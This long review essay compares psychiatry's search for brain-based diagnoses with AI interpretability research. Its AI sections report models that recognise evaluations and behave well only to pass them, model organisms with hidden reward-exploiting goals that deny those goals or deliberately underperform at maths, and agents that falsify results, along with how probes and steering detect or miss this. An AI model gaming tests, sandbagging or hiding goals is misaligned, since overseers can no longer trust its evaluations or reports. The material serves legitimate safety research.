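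Schizophrenia is the main example. Most people have an unspoken sense that their thoughts and sensations are their own, which phenomenologists call the minimal self. *Self-disorders in schizophrenia-spectrum disorders* explains that this sense weakens in schizophrenia. Patients may watch their own minds constantly, feel that they do not fully exist, or experience thoughts as if they were physical objects.

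A tired student and a patient with schizophrenia might both say yes if asked whether they ever feel unreal, and a clinician would have to talk to them to find out that they meant different things. In *The psychiatric interview*, Nordgaard, Sass and Parnas (2012) criticise research that relies on fully structured interviews for this reason. They argue that the interviewer has to help turn an experience into something that counts as a symptom.

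Parnas and his colleagues built an interview to measure the disturbance, the Examination of Anomalous Self-Experience (EASE). Its 57 items cover the stream of thought, self-awareness, the body, the boundary between self and others, and changes in outlook, as Soerensen, Nordgaard and colleagues (2025) describe in *Self-disorders in schizophrenia spectrum disorders*. In the simpler scoring method, a trained interviewer gives one point for each item that is present. Estradé, La-Torraca-Vittori and colleagues (2026), in *Basic Self-disorders Across Psychiatric Diagnoses and Risk Syndromes*, combined the results of 38 studies, most of which used this method:

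| Group | People | Average score (0 to 57) |
|---|---|---|
| Schizotypal disorder (a milder relative of schizophrenia) | 94 | 19.1 |
| Schizophrenia and closely related psychoses | 334 | 17.8 |
| Borderline personality disorder | 27 | 14.7 |
| People at high risk of psychosis | 230 | 13.9 |
| Panic disorder | 47 | 13.1 |
| Other psychoses, such as psychotic bipolar disorder | 48 | 8.6 |
| Asperger's syndrome | 22 | 7.4 |
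| Mood disorders | 9 | 5.7 |
| Obsessive-compulsive disorder | 12 | 5.3 |
| Healthy people | 130 | 0.8 |

Burgin, Reniers and Humpston (2022), in *Prevalence and assessment of self-disorders in the schizophrenia spectrum*, found that people on the spectrum scored 1.6 standard deviations higher on self-disorders than comparison groups. If scores in both groups followed bell curves with the same spread, the best cut-off would classify about 79% of people correctly.

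The best support for the phenomenological argument is a Danish study in that review. Nilsson and colleagues compared 29 people with schizotypal disorder and 22 with Asperger's syndrome, whose ordinary psychiatric symptoms overlapped. The schizotypal group averaged 25.2 on the EASE, an interview about experience, and the Asperger's group averaged 7.4. The EASE therefore separated two groups that a symptom interview might have confused.

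An earlier study of 226 people suggested that a score of 11 or higher is specific to the schizophrenia spectrum. If scores are normally distributed, however, about 70% of the patients with borderline personality disorder and 60% of those with panic disorder would reach that threshold. Estradé and colleagues suggest that some of these patients had an unrecognised vulnerability to schizophrenia. The panic patients were severely ill, had not responded to treatment, and had not been systematically checked for schizotypal traits. Alternatively, trauma or overwhelming emotion may also disturb the self. Each group comes from a single study, so it is too early to choose between these explanations.

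There are also reasons to be cautious about the gap itself. Burgin and colleagues describe all 15 of their studies as open-label, so knowing the diagnosis may have influenced how interviewers scored. Eight of the 15 came from Denmark, where the scale's developers work, although Estradé and colleagues found no significant difference between Danish and other results for the schizophrenia spectrum. The scale has also mostly been tested against the diagnoses that phenomenologists distrust. If anything, its results support those diagnoses, since broad diagnostic groups explained 70% of the variation in scores between studies.

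RDoC includes "understanding of self" among its constructs and self-report among its units of analysis, and its supporters could cite both in reply. But Estradé and colleagues say nobody has properly validated the self-report questionnaires against the EASE interview, and *The RDoC Controversy* says the domains are less developed for distorted reality and disordered thought than for cognition or depression.

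The phenomenological argument doesn't rule out a circuit for the sense of self, and one study in Burgin and colleagues' review hints at a link. Nelson and colleagues tested 123 people on source monitoring, the ability to tell where an experience came from, such as whether they said a word or heard it. Test scores and group membership together explained about 40% of the variance in EASE scores, though some of that must reflect differences between patients and healthy volunteers.

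The more modest version of the argument is convincing. *Schizophrenic Consciousness in the Light of the Phenomenological Epoché* argues that biologists need a precise description of how schizophrenia alters experience to know what to look for. A good description could help them as much as the description of cataplexy helped narcolepsy research.

### When a difference is a dysfunction

Suppose a scan shows that a woman's amygdala responds to threat twice as strongly as the average person's. The philosopher Jerome Wakefield's work suggests why this does not settle whether she has a disorder:

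1. A scan can show that a circuit works differently from most people's.
2. A difference is not necessarily a fault, since some people are also unusually calm or unusually good at remembering faces.
3. To call it a fault, we need a standard for what the circuit is supposed to do. To call it a disorder, we also need to judge that it does harm.
4. The scan provides neither the standard nor the judgement, so circuit data alone cannot determine who is ill.

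Wakefield defines a disorder as a "harmful dysfunction". Brinkmann (2025) explains in *Situated Psychopathology* that social values determine what counts as harm, while a dysfunction is the failure of a mental mechanism to do what it evolved to do. By this definition, a paratrooper who feels terror before jumping behind enemy lines has no disorder, but someone who feels the same terror in a supermarket has one if a faulty mechanism is responsible.

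Kirmayer and Crafa (2014), in *What kind of science for psychiatry?*, doubt that anyone can define a function without reference to social context. They point out that "normal" can mean common in the population, well adapted to an environment, or expected by a culture, and that a response can be normal in one sense but not in another. A boy who grows up on a violent street may respond more strongly to threat than most children in his country, which may keep him safe at home but get him into trouble at school. His brain scan is the same whichever meaning of "normal" is used to judge him.

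RDoC's leaders can answer that they never claimed it defines mental disorder. Psychiatry at the Margins credits Joshua Gordon, who directed NIMH after Insel, and others with making this clear. Researchers could also base their cut-offs on outcomes, as cardiologists did with blood pressure. Fulford (2014), in *RDoC+*, identifies this analogy with the rest of medicine as the theory underlying RDoC. The analogy works well when everyone agrees on the outcome to avoid, such as a stroke, but people agree less about how much grief is too much or how sociable a person should be.

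In the study of fear reactions that Morris and colleagues describe, heart rate and startle alone would suggest that the strongest reactors were the most ill. The researchers also measured how well people coped with daily life, and without that measure they would not have learned that the weakest reactors were worse off. Specialists in Alzheimer's disease have the same difficulty, since they agree about who has amyloid but disagree about whether to call it a disease. Wakefield's objection therefore means that any classification built on circuit research has to keep distress and impairment, but it does not count against the research itself.

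### Symptoms that cause one another

RDoC's 2010 description of mental illnesses as "disorders of brain circuits" also assumes that the causes lie mainly in circuits. Denny Borsboom, Angélique Cramer and Annemarie Kalis (2019) reject this in *Brain disorders? Not really*. They use network theory, in which a disorder is a set of symptoms that cause one another:

1. Symptoms affect each other directly, as when worry causes insomnia and insomnia causes low mood.
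2. Many of these links depend on what a person's thoughts are about, and on the person's culture and surroundings.
3. If the links are enough to keep the symptoms going, no common cause behind them is necessary.
4. Therefore researchers who look for the brain fault behind the disorder may be looking for something that does not exist.

A feedback loop shows how this could work. Suppose a woman loses her job, and the stress shortens her sleep by an hour a night. Each lost hour lowers her mood by one point the next day, and each point of low mood shortens her sleep by another half hour. Her nightly sleep loss builds up to 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 hours. When she finds work, the loss halves each day and she recovers. But if each point of low mood shortened her sleep by a full hour, the loss would not shrink after she found work. She would have a lasting depression that began with an event and now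 sustains itself, and she would differ from someone who recovers only in how much low mood shortens her sleep.

The network theory explains comorbidity well, because a person with one disorder can develop another through a symptom the two share. But a common cause would also make symptoms occur together, so correlations between symptoms measured at one time cannot distinguish the two explanations. Both can also be true of the same disorder. The symptoms of general paresis surely made one another worse, but a bacterium caused the disease. The large genetic overlap among depression, anxiety and PTSD suggests some shared vulnerability, though a gene that disturbs sleep could also produce that overlap if poor sleep led to other symptoms of all three.

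The objection about the content of symptoms is harder to answer. A man who believes that his food is poisoned stops eating, and we can understand the link between these two symptoms only if we know what he believes. A neuroscientist can reply that the belief is in the man's brain, so a complete account of the brain would include it. That may be true in principle, but for now a psychiatrist has to ask him what he believes.

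Network theory challenges RDoC's early slogan more than its constructs. Sleep-wake regulation, for example, is a construct that a researcher could study as one link in the woman's loop. Morris and colleagues list the network approach beside HiTOP as another attempt to rethink diagnosis. The best test of network theory would be to randomise patients to a treatment for one symptom, such as insomnia, and check whether the others improve afterwards, much as NIMH requires for its targets.

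### Culture and circumstances

Kirmayer and Crafa also see causes outside the individual circuit. They argue that because circuits work as parts of larger circuits and brains adapt to social worlds, the same circuit may do different things in different settings. If so, measuring the circuit cannot explain a symptom without information about the setting.

Their example is oxytocin, a hormone that researchers link with trust and bonding. It may instead make people more sensitive to social cues, in which case its effect would depend on who they are with. The laboratory setting may matter too, because a person with schizophrenia or autism may respond to lying in a scanner differently from a healthy volunteer. A difference between their scans could therefore reflect their reactions to the scanner as much as to the task.

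People's explanations of their own experience also matter. Someone who takes a racing heart for a heart attack may panic, while someone who blames strong coffee probably will not. Morris and colleagues quote a critic who made a similar point about animal research: "One cannot study in rats the belief that one is worthless."

Kirmayer and Crafa also find an inconsistency in the RDoC design. Cuthbert suggested studying the reward circuit in almost everyone who seeks treatment, whatever the diagnosis. RDoC's proponents had criticised the DSM for grouping unlike patients together, but this study would do so on a larger scale, on the assumption that the circuit does much the same thing in all of them. Kirmayer and Crafa add that illness may have features that never appear in milder form. An infection, for example, can put tissue into a state not found in healthy people, and a dimension that runs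 from normal to abnormal would miss it.

Morris and colleagues answer that the framework now includes environment and development. One of their examples is a study of patients with mood and anxiety disorders, whose brain responses to emotional scenes ranged from blunted to very strong. Responses were weaker in patients with more trauma, whatever their diagnosis.

This is an improvement, but it only partly meets the objection. The study treats trauma as something that happened to a patient and left a trace in the brain. Kirmayer and Crafa had acknowledged that RDoC mentioned the environment, but they complained that it did so mainly as physical circumstances or single events, and that studies of communities and life stories had no obvious place in it. Marek's 2026 study of American children has since strengthened the objection, because it found that neighbourhood had the strongest links with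 brain connections.

#### Situated psychopathology

Brinkmann, a Danish psychologist, tries to combine the two sides. He begins with the evolutionary psychiatrist Randolph Nesse's complaint that psychiatrists mistake symptoms for diseases. A cough or fever is usually the body's way of dealing with an illness, and anxiety or low mood may be a response to a bad situation.

RDoC looks for a fault in the brain behind the symptoms, while the Power Threat Meaning Framework, a British alternative to diagnosis, looks for events in the person's life. The framework replaces "What is wrong with you?" with "What has happened to you?" Its simple explanation for comorbidity is that the circumstances that frighten people also tend to make them despair.

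Brinkmann thinks each approach lacks what the other offers. The British framework neglects the damage that people still carry after their circumstances improve, and it sets aside dementia and autism. He proposes instead that a disorder is always a relation between a person and a situation. He also argues that people live in "ecosocial niches" (their physical and social surroundings), that part of a disorder can lie outside the person, and that the brain is a social organ. He draws on the psychiatrist Thomas Fuchs, who holds that the living person, not the brain, thinks and feels, and that the brain makes this possible.

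These principles rule out explanations based only on the brain or only on circumstances, but they do not determine how much each contributes in a given patient, which a doctor needs to know when choosing between a drug, a therapy and help with housing.

### Diagnoses that patients can use now

Clinicians object on more practical grounds that a diagnosis should help a doctor predict how an illness will develop and choose a treatment, and a score on an RDoC construct doesn't yet help with either. Doctors also have to make yes-or-no decisions. Kirmayer and Crafa recount that opponents of a dimensional DSM-5 objected that dimensions were unwieldy and only postponed the choice of whether to treat.

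*Understanding as a bottleneck for the data-driven approach to psychiatric science* (2023) argues that outcomes depend partly on how patients make sense of their illness, and that models trained on large datasets have no straightforward way to improve that understanding. Kirmayer and Crafa fear that doctors will treat a biological measurement and neglect the patient.

RDoC's defenders usually reply that it is for research and does not compete with the DSM. Morris and colleagues, who include Cuthbert and Gordon, say NIMH never stopped funding research on the existing diagnostic categories. This answers anyone who thinks NIMH wants to take diagnoses away from doctors, though Insel's 2013 blog post gave people good reason to think so.

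Morris and colleagues also offer evidence that the approach could help clinicians. Among children with ADHD, those with an irritable emotional profile had the most persistent symptoms, and the profiles predicted outcomes better than the standard measures did. Symptoms also tended to fade in children whose working memory caught up with their age group. Doctors could use such findings to decide which children to follow closely. But the findings come from measures of emotional traits and cognitive performance, so they are better evidence for classifying patients by dimensions than by circuits.

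### What the money could have done instead

A research programme uses money that could have gone elsewhere, even if it does no harm. Critics often quote what Insel told *Wired* in 2017, two years after he left NIMH. He said he had spent 13 years pushing the neuroscience and genetics of mental disorders, at a cost of about $20 billion. He thought this had produced many impressive papers but had not reduced suicides or hospital stays, or improved recovery for the tens of millions of people with a mental illness. He held himself accountable for that.

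The remark is a striking admission, but it is not a judgment of RDoC. The $20 billion is roughly NIMH's total spending over his term, and RDoC began about seven years into it. Perlis's analysis of grants gives a better sense of scale. About a fifth of the grants in his sample were transdiagnostic. If they were of average size, they received about $3.5 billion of the sample's $17.7 billion over two decades, and NIMH would have funded some of them without RDoC. Suicide and hospital admissions also depend on things a research institute does not control, such as insurance and the number of hospital beds.

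Critics who want more research on delivering care have a good argument. Brinkmann cites an estimate that more than half of people with most mental disorders receive no treatment. Suppose 50 of every 100 people with depression are untreated. If those 50 started an antidepressant, seven or eight more people would respond, since the average benefit is about 15 percentage points beyond placebo. The moderately accurate marker in the earlier example would add at most five responders per 100 patients treated, or two or three among the 50 already in treatment. Reaching untreated people with existing drugs would help about three times as many people as choosing drugs better for those already treated.

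This calculation compares two results, not two research budgets. NIMH does not pay for most people's care, and research on delivering treatment might narrow the gap only a little or not at all. To show that NIMH spent its money badly, critics would need to estimate how much good each extra dollar of that research does, and neither Insel's remark nor the spending totals include such an estimate. Even if everyone with depression took an antidepressant, the drugs would add nothing beyond placebo for about 85 of every 100 people, and only better treatments could change that.

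## Judging AI systems by their internals: methods and results

AI researchers who want to judge models by their internals worry that a model may behave well only because it recognises a test. This happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Before releasing the model in 2025, Anthropic ran it through its existing alignment tests and found that the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. According to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the model had become much better at noticing evaluations and chose the most ethical action to pass.

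### A strong claim and a weak one

The strong claim is that only internal evidence can justify a statement about a model's dispositions. The weak claim is that such evidence adds something to behavioural evidence. The argument for the strong claim goes roughly like this:

1. Good behaviour in tests cannot distinguish an honest model from a capable deceptive one that recognises them.
2. A model would find it much harder to fake its internal computations than its replies.
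3. Only its internals can therefore reveal whether it is honest.

The first step is plausible, though it does not apply to tests that the model fails to recognise. Most of the disagreement is about what follows from the second step, because researchers still have to interpret a model's computations correctly even if the model cannot fake them.

Amodei, who runs Anthropic, comes close to the strong claim in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He compares looking for deceit in a model's behaviour to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. He wants an "MRI for AI", a scan that would probably catch tendencies to lie or seek power, and he would bet strongly on having one within five to ten years. Anthropic aims for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. But Amodei expects developers to use the scan alongside other methods.

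Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) go a little further in *Aligning AI Through Internal Understanding*. They argue that stress tests and training on human preferences cannot reliably expose internal deception, and they want internal transparency to be a basic requirement. But even they call interpretability a complement to the other methods.

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, used to believe the strong claim and now argues for the weak one. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he accepts that behavioural tests are deeply flawed but thinks the usual argument for interpretability holds it to a lower standard. Interpretability tools also make errors, and researchers who find no deceptive mechanism may have missed one. He expects neither approach to be highly reliable against systems far smarter than people, and would combine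 them.

Nanda also thinks researchers can do more with behaviour than run a fixed list of tests. They can read the model's written reasoning, edit it so that the model seems to have concluded it is not being tested, or put the same question to many copies and look for inconsistencies. One reader replied that companies train their products heavily to give friendly-looking replies. Behavioural methods that work on research models may therefore work less well on commercial ones, whose internals may be a more faithful guide than their words. That is a good reason to look inside, but it supports only the weak claim.

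Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, object to trying to explain AI models through individual circuits. They doubt that anyone can reduce the behaviour of a leading model, whose weights take up terabytes, to an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. A short explanation would also leave out the rare cases, where much of the danger is. They would have AI researchers study patterns of activity across many neurons instead, much as meteorologists study the weather without tracking every molecule. They therefore reject mechanistic interpretability in the narrow sense but not evidence from internals. Their argument is strong against attempts to explain a whole model but weaker against attempts to answer one question about it.

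Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, nearly reverse the strong claim. They would study behaviour across many kinds of conversation first and use internals in support. Philosophers distinguish believing something from accepting it for practical purposes, as a lawyer might accept a client's innocence. A belief stays the same across contexts, while an acceptance can change with the stakes. An internal signal that tracks "true" in one dataset could be either, and researchers can only tell which by varying the context and watching what the model does. This argument is persuasive about what an internal signal means, but less so about models that recognise when they are being tested, a problem Friedman and Duede mention but leave for future behavioural studies to solve.

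### Probes for deception

The simplest method is a probe, a classifier that reads a model's activations, the lists of numbers that pass between its layers as it processes text. Nanda told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called simple and boring but effective. Researchers usually build a deception probe like this:

1. They have the model produce the same statement twice, once under an instruction to be honest and once under an instruction to deceive.
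2. They record the activations x at one layer for each token, which is a word or part of a word.
3. They fit weights w and a constant b so that the score 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b)) is close to 1 for deceptive statements and close to 0 for honest ones.
4. They combine the scores across a reply, for example by taking the highest, and choose a threshold above which the probe raises a flag.
5. They test the probe on replies of a different kind.

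The last step matters most because nobody will instruct a model to deceive in real use. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) recounts how Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested their probes on scenarios in which models deceived without an instruction, such as insider trading. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) describes another approach, in which Cooney and colleagues asked the model "Did you lie?" after its reply and read the activations from its answer, hoping the question would make a lie easier to detect.

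Probes can do well on the kind of text they were trained on. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained probes to tell deceptive from honest arguments about factual questions. The probes did no better than chance on small models (1.5 billion parameters), but were 70% to 80% accurate on larger ones (more than 7 billion) and over 90% accurate on versions of the larger models that reason at length before answering. The team also repeatedly searched the activations for a direction that marked deception, removing each one before searching again. They found from 20 to nearly 100 such directions, depending on the model, so there was no single deception signal to monitor or remove.

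*The Geometry of Lies* (2026) reports that a probe that is nearly perfect on familiar text can do worse than chance on other text. Researchers have found probes that respond to negation, to how probable the text is, to style, and to scenarios that merely involve deception. A probe that relies on one of these features gives the wrong answer wherever that feature doesn't match the truth.

Researchers can fix some of this with small changes to the training data. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), adding four styles of writing to the training data produced probes that worked on styles they had not seen. But some probes detected the instruction to deceive rather than the deception itself, so they raised a flag even when the model's answer was correct. A developer could use such a probe to detect that someone has told a model to deceive, but not to determine whether the model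 succeeded.

*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) discusses a benchmark with several kinds of lie. Standard detectors often failed to carry over from one kind to another, particularly when the transcript contained no sign of the lie. Developers most need internal evidence in these cases, since a careful reader could catch the other lies.

### What a flag is worth

Even a probe that works as intended will mostly raise false alarms if deception is rare. Suppose 1 reply in 10,000 is deceptive, and the probe catches 95% of deceptive replies and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. In a million replies, it would flag 95 of the 100 deceptive ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 honest ones. Only 95 of the 10,094 flags, or about 1 in 100, would be correct.

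If the probe could keep catching 95% of deceptive replies, a lower rate of false flags would help a lot:

| Honest replies wrongly flagged | False flags per million replies | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | about 1 in 100 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | about 1 in 12 |
| 0.01% | 100 | about 1 in 2 |

The probe in the first row is still useful to a developer who can have reviewers check its flags. The reviewers would find 95 of the 100 deceptive replies by reading about 1% of all replies. But a flag would be a bad reason to block a reply automatically or to accuse a model of lying.

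Judging the whole model from the number of flags is harder still. The probe would flag 1% of replies from a model that never deceives and 1.0094% from a model that deceives once in 10,000 replies. If a small change in people's conversations raised the probe's false-flag rate from 1% to 1.01%, the honest model would be flagged about as often as the deceptive one.

A stricter threshold also catches less deception. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes on transcripts in which AI agents worked through tasks with software tools, sometimes falsifying things under pressure. Its best probe had an AUROC of 0.979. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive example scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The probe caught 56.8% of the transcripts with falsification when the threshold was set to flag 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% when it was set to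 flag 1%.

False flags also add up over many turns. If they occurred independently, an honest transcript of 20 turns would have about a one-in-three chance of at least one at the 2% setting. The probes also read the activations of a second model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it replayed the transcripts, rather than those of the Gemini agent that did the falsifying. They could therefore detect only what the transcripts revealed.

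### Sparse autoencoders

A probe finds only what researchers thought to look for. Researchers hoped that another tool, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), would list a model's concepts without anyone having to name them first. This is difficult because models pack more concepts into their activations than they have neurons, so one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Researchers call this superposition. An SAE is a separate network that tries to undo it:

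1. It turns each activation x into a much longer list of numbers, called latents, most of which are zero.
2. It rebuilds the activation from the few active latents, each of which adds its own direction in a certain strength. The result is an approximation, x̂.
3. Training minimises |x − x̂|² + λ × (number of active latents), where λ sets how heavily to penalise using many latents.
4. Researchers, or another AI model, read the texts that activate each latent most and give it a name.

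Amodei reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million such concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, and he thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more.

Google DeepMind's team then tested whether SAEs help with a practical task, detecting harmful requests to Gemma 2, one of the company's smaller models (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025, *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*). Some requests included jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's refusals. The team trained its classifiers on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. It expected a classifier built on a few meaningful latents not to rely on accidental patterns, and so to do better on the new examples than an ordinary probe.

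The ordinary probe had an AUROC of 0.999 on the new examples. A classifier using a single SAE latent could not fit the training data. One using about 20 latents could, but it did clearly worse than the probe on the new examples, and retraining the SAEs on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap. An ordinary probe also did worse with the SAE's reconstructed activations than with the originals, so the SAE was losing information that mattered.

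SAEs did help the team find a fault in its data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless requests seemed to respond to question marks, and only the harmless set contained questions. The team fixed this before training its probes, which makes the probes look slightly better. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simpler methods could uncover such faults about as well. They also found no way of adding SAEs to ordinary classifiers that consistently improved them.

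In March 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced that it would give basic SAE research a lower priority. The team would not have changed course because of its own result alone, but other groups had found similar failures, and it reasoned that a real breakthrough should beat simple methods more easily. This reasoning seems right, although harmful intent may be a poor test of SAEs. If harmful intent is a loose mixture of many concepts, even a perfect SAE would have no single latent for it. The team still recommends SAEs for exploring a model when researchers do not yet know what they are looking for.

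### Steering

Probes and SAEs only observe a model. With steering, researchers change its activations and see whether its behaviour changes too:

1. They give the model two prompts that differ in one respect, such as one that looks like a test and one that looks like ordinary use.
2. They subtract one set of activations from the other. The difference, v, is a direction that stands roughly for "this is a test".
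3. While the model answers new prompts, they replace the activation x with x + αv. A positive α strengthens the idea and a negative α weakens it.
4. They compare the model's behaviour with and without the change.

In one demonstration, Anthropic strengthened the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its models, and the model then brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

Anthropic used the same technique on Claude Sonnet 4.5 after the model scored a suspicious 0% for misaligned behaviour. When Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a direction for recognising evaluations, the model showed misaligned behaviour roughly 8% of the time. The best direction came from a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not find a better one.

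This is the best evidence so far that looking inside a model can matter, because the behavioural tests alone had given a false result. But it supports the weak claim better than the strong one. Steering made the model less likely to treat the tests as tests, and Anthropic then measured what the model did, so the steering itself did not reveal whether the model was misaligned.

The 8% figure may also be too low, because the steering only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested, or too high, because changing the activations might itself have caused some of the misbehaviour. Google DeepMind describes ruling out such side effects as a core difficulty. One check is to push the activations equally far in an unrelated direction and see whether misbehaviour rises as much.

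*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* reports that a direction can be useful for detecting deception without being useful for controlling it. A developer who removed the direction that a probe relies on might therefore stop the probe from working and leave the deception in place.

### Audits of models with a planted flaw

In most of these experiments the researchers know what they are looking for, unlike a real auditor. In 2025 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a more realistic test on a model organism, meaning a model trained to have a known flaw. Its hidden objective was to exploit errors in the reward models, the programs that score a model's replies during training, to get higher scores. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it.

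Amodei notes that some of the successful teams made good use of interpretability tools. But all three successful teams also had the model's training data, while the fourth team had neither the data nor the internals and could only send the model messages. The experiment therefore shows that auditors need more than the ability to send messages, but not that access to the internals was why the three teams succeeded. Searching the training data by meaning, which requires no interpretability tools, later proved a good alternative to searching it with SAEs.

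*Telling FIBS* (2026) compares probes with other methods more directly. Its team trained probes on one kind of falsehood and tested them on lies that model organisms told about themselves. The newer types of probe matched or beat methods that used the models' replies or asked the models directly. They classified every model organism well except one that deliberately did badly at maths, for which the AUROC was 63%.

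One model organism denied having a hidden goal. With an "enterprise tier" user, the probes caught 94% of its false denials at a false-positive rate of 2%. With a "free tier" user they caught 2%, which is no better than flagging at random. Perhaps the probes missed the lie, or perhaps the goal was inactive with those users and the model was not lying in the same sense. An auditor who checked only the free tier would have found no sign of the goal, so Friedman and Duede's advice to vary the context applies to internal evidence as well.

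A planted flaw may also be easier to find than one that arises by accident. Google DeepMind's team warns that a lie detector could score very well on a benchmark by catching explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie now, but still miss strategic deception.

### Use in decisions about release

The Sonnet 4.5 audit shows that researchers can already use internal evidence before a release to check behavioural tests that a model may have recognised as tests. Nanda's team has moved towards this sort of use. In a December talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) cited the Sonnet work as a reason to stop trying to understand models completely and to focus on tasks where researchers can measure whether a method helps.

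Amodei expects scans to become a key part of how developers test and release their most capable models, such as those at Anthropic's AI Safety Level 4. In 2025 he still thought it was too early for governments to mandate them, because it was unclear what a law should require. *AgentDecept*'s probe would have passed a demanding minimum AUROC, which would be an easy rule to write, yet it missed four out of five deceptive transcripts at its stricter setting.

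## Which causes of psychiatry's difficulties apply to AI models

Some detectors that AI researchers have built score far better on their own tests than any brain scan for depression. Whether this lead lasts depends partly on why psychiatrists found the work so hard. Some of their difficulties come from working with living brains, and AI researchers can mostly avoid those. Others come from trying to match inner mechanisms to behaviour, and should also arise in a neural network.

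### Difficulties that AI researchers can mostly avoid

Brain scans measure nerve activity indirectly and often unreliably. Researchers can read every activation in a neural network directly, and running the same model on the same text produces almost exactly the same activations each time.

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen 2.5, an open model with 7 billion parameters, 400 short patient cases. Doctors had judged that 144 of them involved a hazard such as an overdose. A probe on the model's activations separated the hazardous cases from the harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.982, which corresponds to a balanced accuracy of about 93% if the probe's scores for the two groups follow bell curves of equal spread. The best of Winter and colleagues' models for detecting depression reached 62%.

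Recording a model's activations exactly does not guarantee an exact measurement of a disposition, because activations change with the prompt. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) reports that language models are so sensitive to wording that their scores on psychological tests can be unreliable. An auditor therefore has to sample many prompts, much as a doctor measures blood pressure on several days. Repeated testing is much easier with a model, because it does not get used to the test the way volunteers do when they are repeatedly shown frightened faces.

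AI researchers can switch off part of a model, run it again and then restore it, whereas psychiatrists can rarely switch off part of a patient's brain to see what happens. In *Model Medicine*, Jeong (2026) removed one component from the first layer of a Llama model, and the model could no longer produce coherent text. The damage was almost the same whether or not the model had been trained to follow instructions.

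Interventions like this can settle disputes that observation cannot. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) recounts how psychologists found that dogs given shocks they could not stop later failed to escape shocks they could have ended. One theory held that the dogs had learned they were helpless, and another that passivity is the default and animals have to learn that they are in control. Both theories predicted the same behaviour, so the dispute lasted for decades, until Amat and colleagues silenced part of the frontal cortex in rats that could stop their shocks. The rats still learned to stop them, but a day later they were as passive as rats that had never had control, which supports the second theory. A comparable experiment on a neural network might take an afternoon.

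Schulz and Scheuber also note that researchers can keep an identical copy of a model as a control. Nobody can compare a traumatized patient with a copy of that patient who never had the trauma.

The third advantage is that AI researchers can create models with known flaws on which to test a marker. They can do this by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. Psychiatrists had no group of patients with a confirmed circuit fault on which to test a marker for depression. But flaws planted by fine-tuning can be unrealistically easy to find.

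*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder et al., 2025) studied 33 model organisms, including some with false beliefs about baking and some that gave risky financial advice. The researchers ran each organism and its original version on 10,000 unrelated texts and computed the difference between their activations. The difference in the first few tokens was enough to reveal the training. For a baking model, the words that best matched this difference included "culinary". An AI agent with access to these differences was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training as agents that could only send the models messages, and over 30 times better at identifying the details.

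Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed these traces, so a flaw that arises in ordinary training, on widely varied text, would probably be harder to detect. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes scoring organisms for realism. One score is how often a classifier can tell the organism's written reasoning from the original model's, ideally 50% of the time, the rate expected from guessing. Another is what share of the words recovered from the organism's activations relate to the planted flaw, ideally zero. Without such scores, success on a model organism is like Noguchi and Moore's success with patients whose diagnosis was already fairly certain.

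### Difficulties that remain

RDoC's founders wanted to stop defining disorders by behaviour. A probe for deception still relies on behaviour, because it learns from examples labelled by behaviour. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) takes 16 types of deception, including the white lie, the bluff and the forgery, from a 1991 book about human abilities. An AI model wrote an honest and a dishonest instruction for each type, and the researchers trained probes on the pairs. Such a probe may detect bluffing very well, but it cannot show that bluffing is a real category inside the model. Geneticists who start from DSM diagnoses have the same problem.

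Several labels can also fit the same data. Friedman and Duede point out that probes for the board state in an Othello-playing model give very different results depending on whether researchers use the labels "black" and "white" or "my turn" and "your turn". Similarly, a probe meant to detect truth might have learned to detect what experts widely believe.

If every training example comes from a model that is answering honestly, "true" and "what the model is about to say" always coincide, and a probe may learn either. A probe that learned the second will be wrong almost every time the model lies. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) warns that these errors do not show that the model has lost track of the truth, and recommends training truth probes on deceptive examples as well.

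Probes can also be confounded, as brain scans were by children's neighbourhoods. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe on a small model's lies about geography, and the probe perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. But *Rift* used a standard prompt template to produce the lies and acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognise the template.

Basu and colleagues' probe may have a similar problem. Doctors wrote 200 of the 400 cases, and 132 of those were hazardous. The other 200 came from real patients' messages, and only 12 were hazardous. A probe that detected only the source of each case would reach an AUROC of about 0.83, so some of their probe's 0.982 may reflect writing style.

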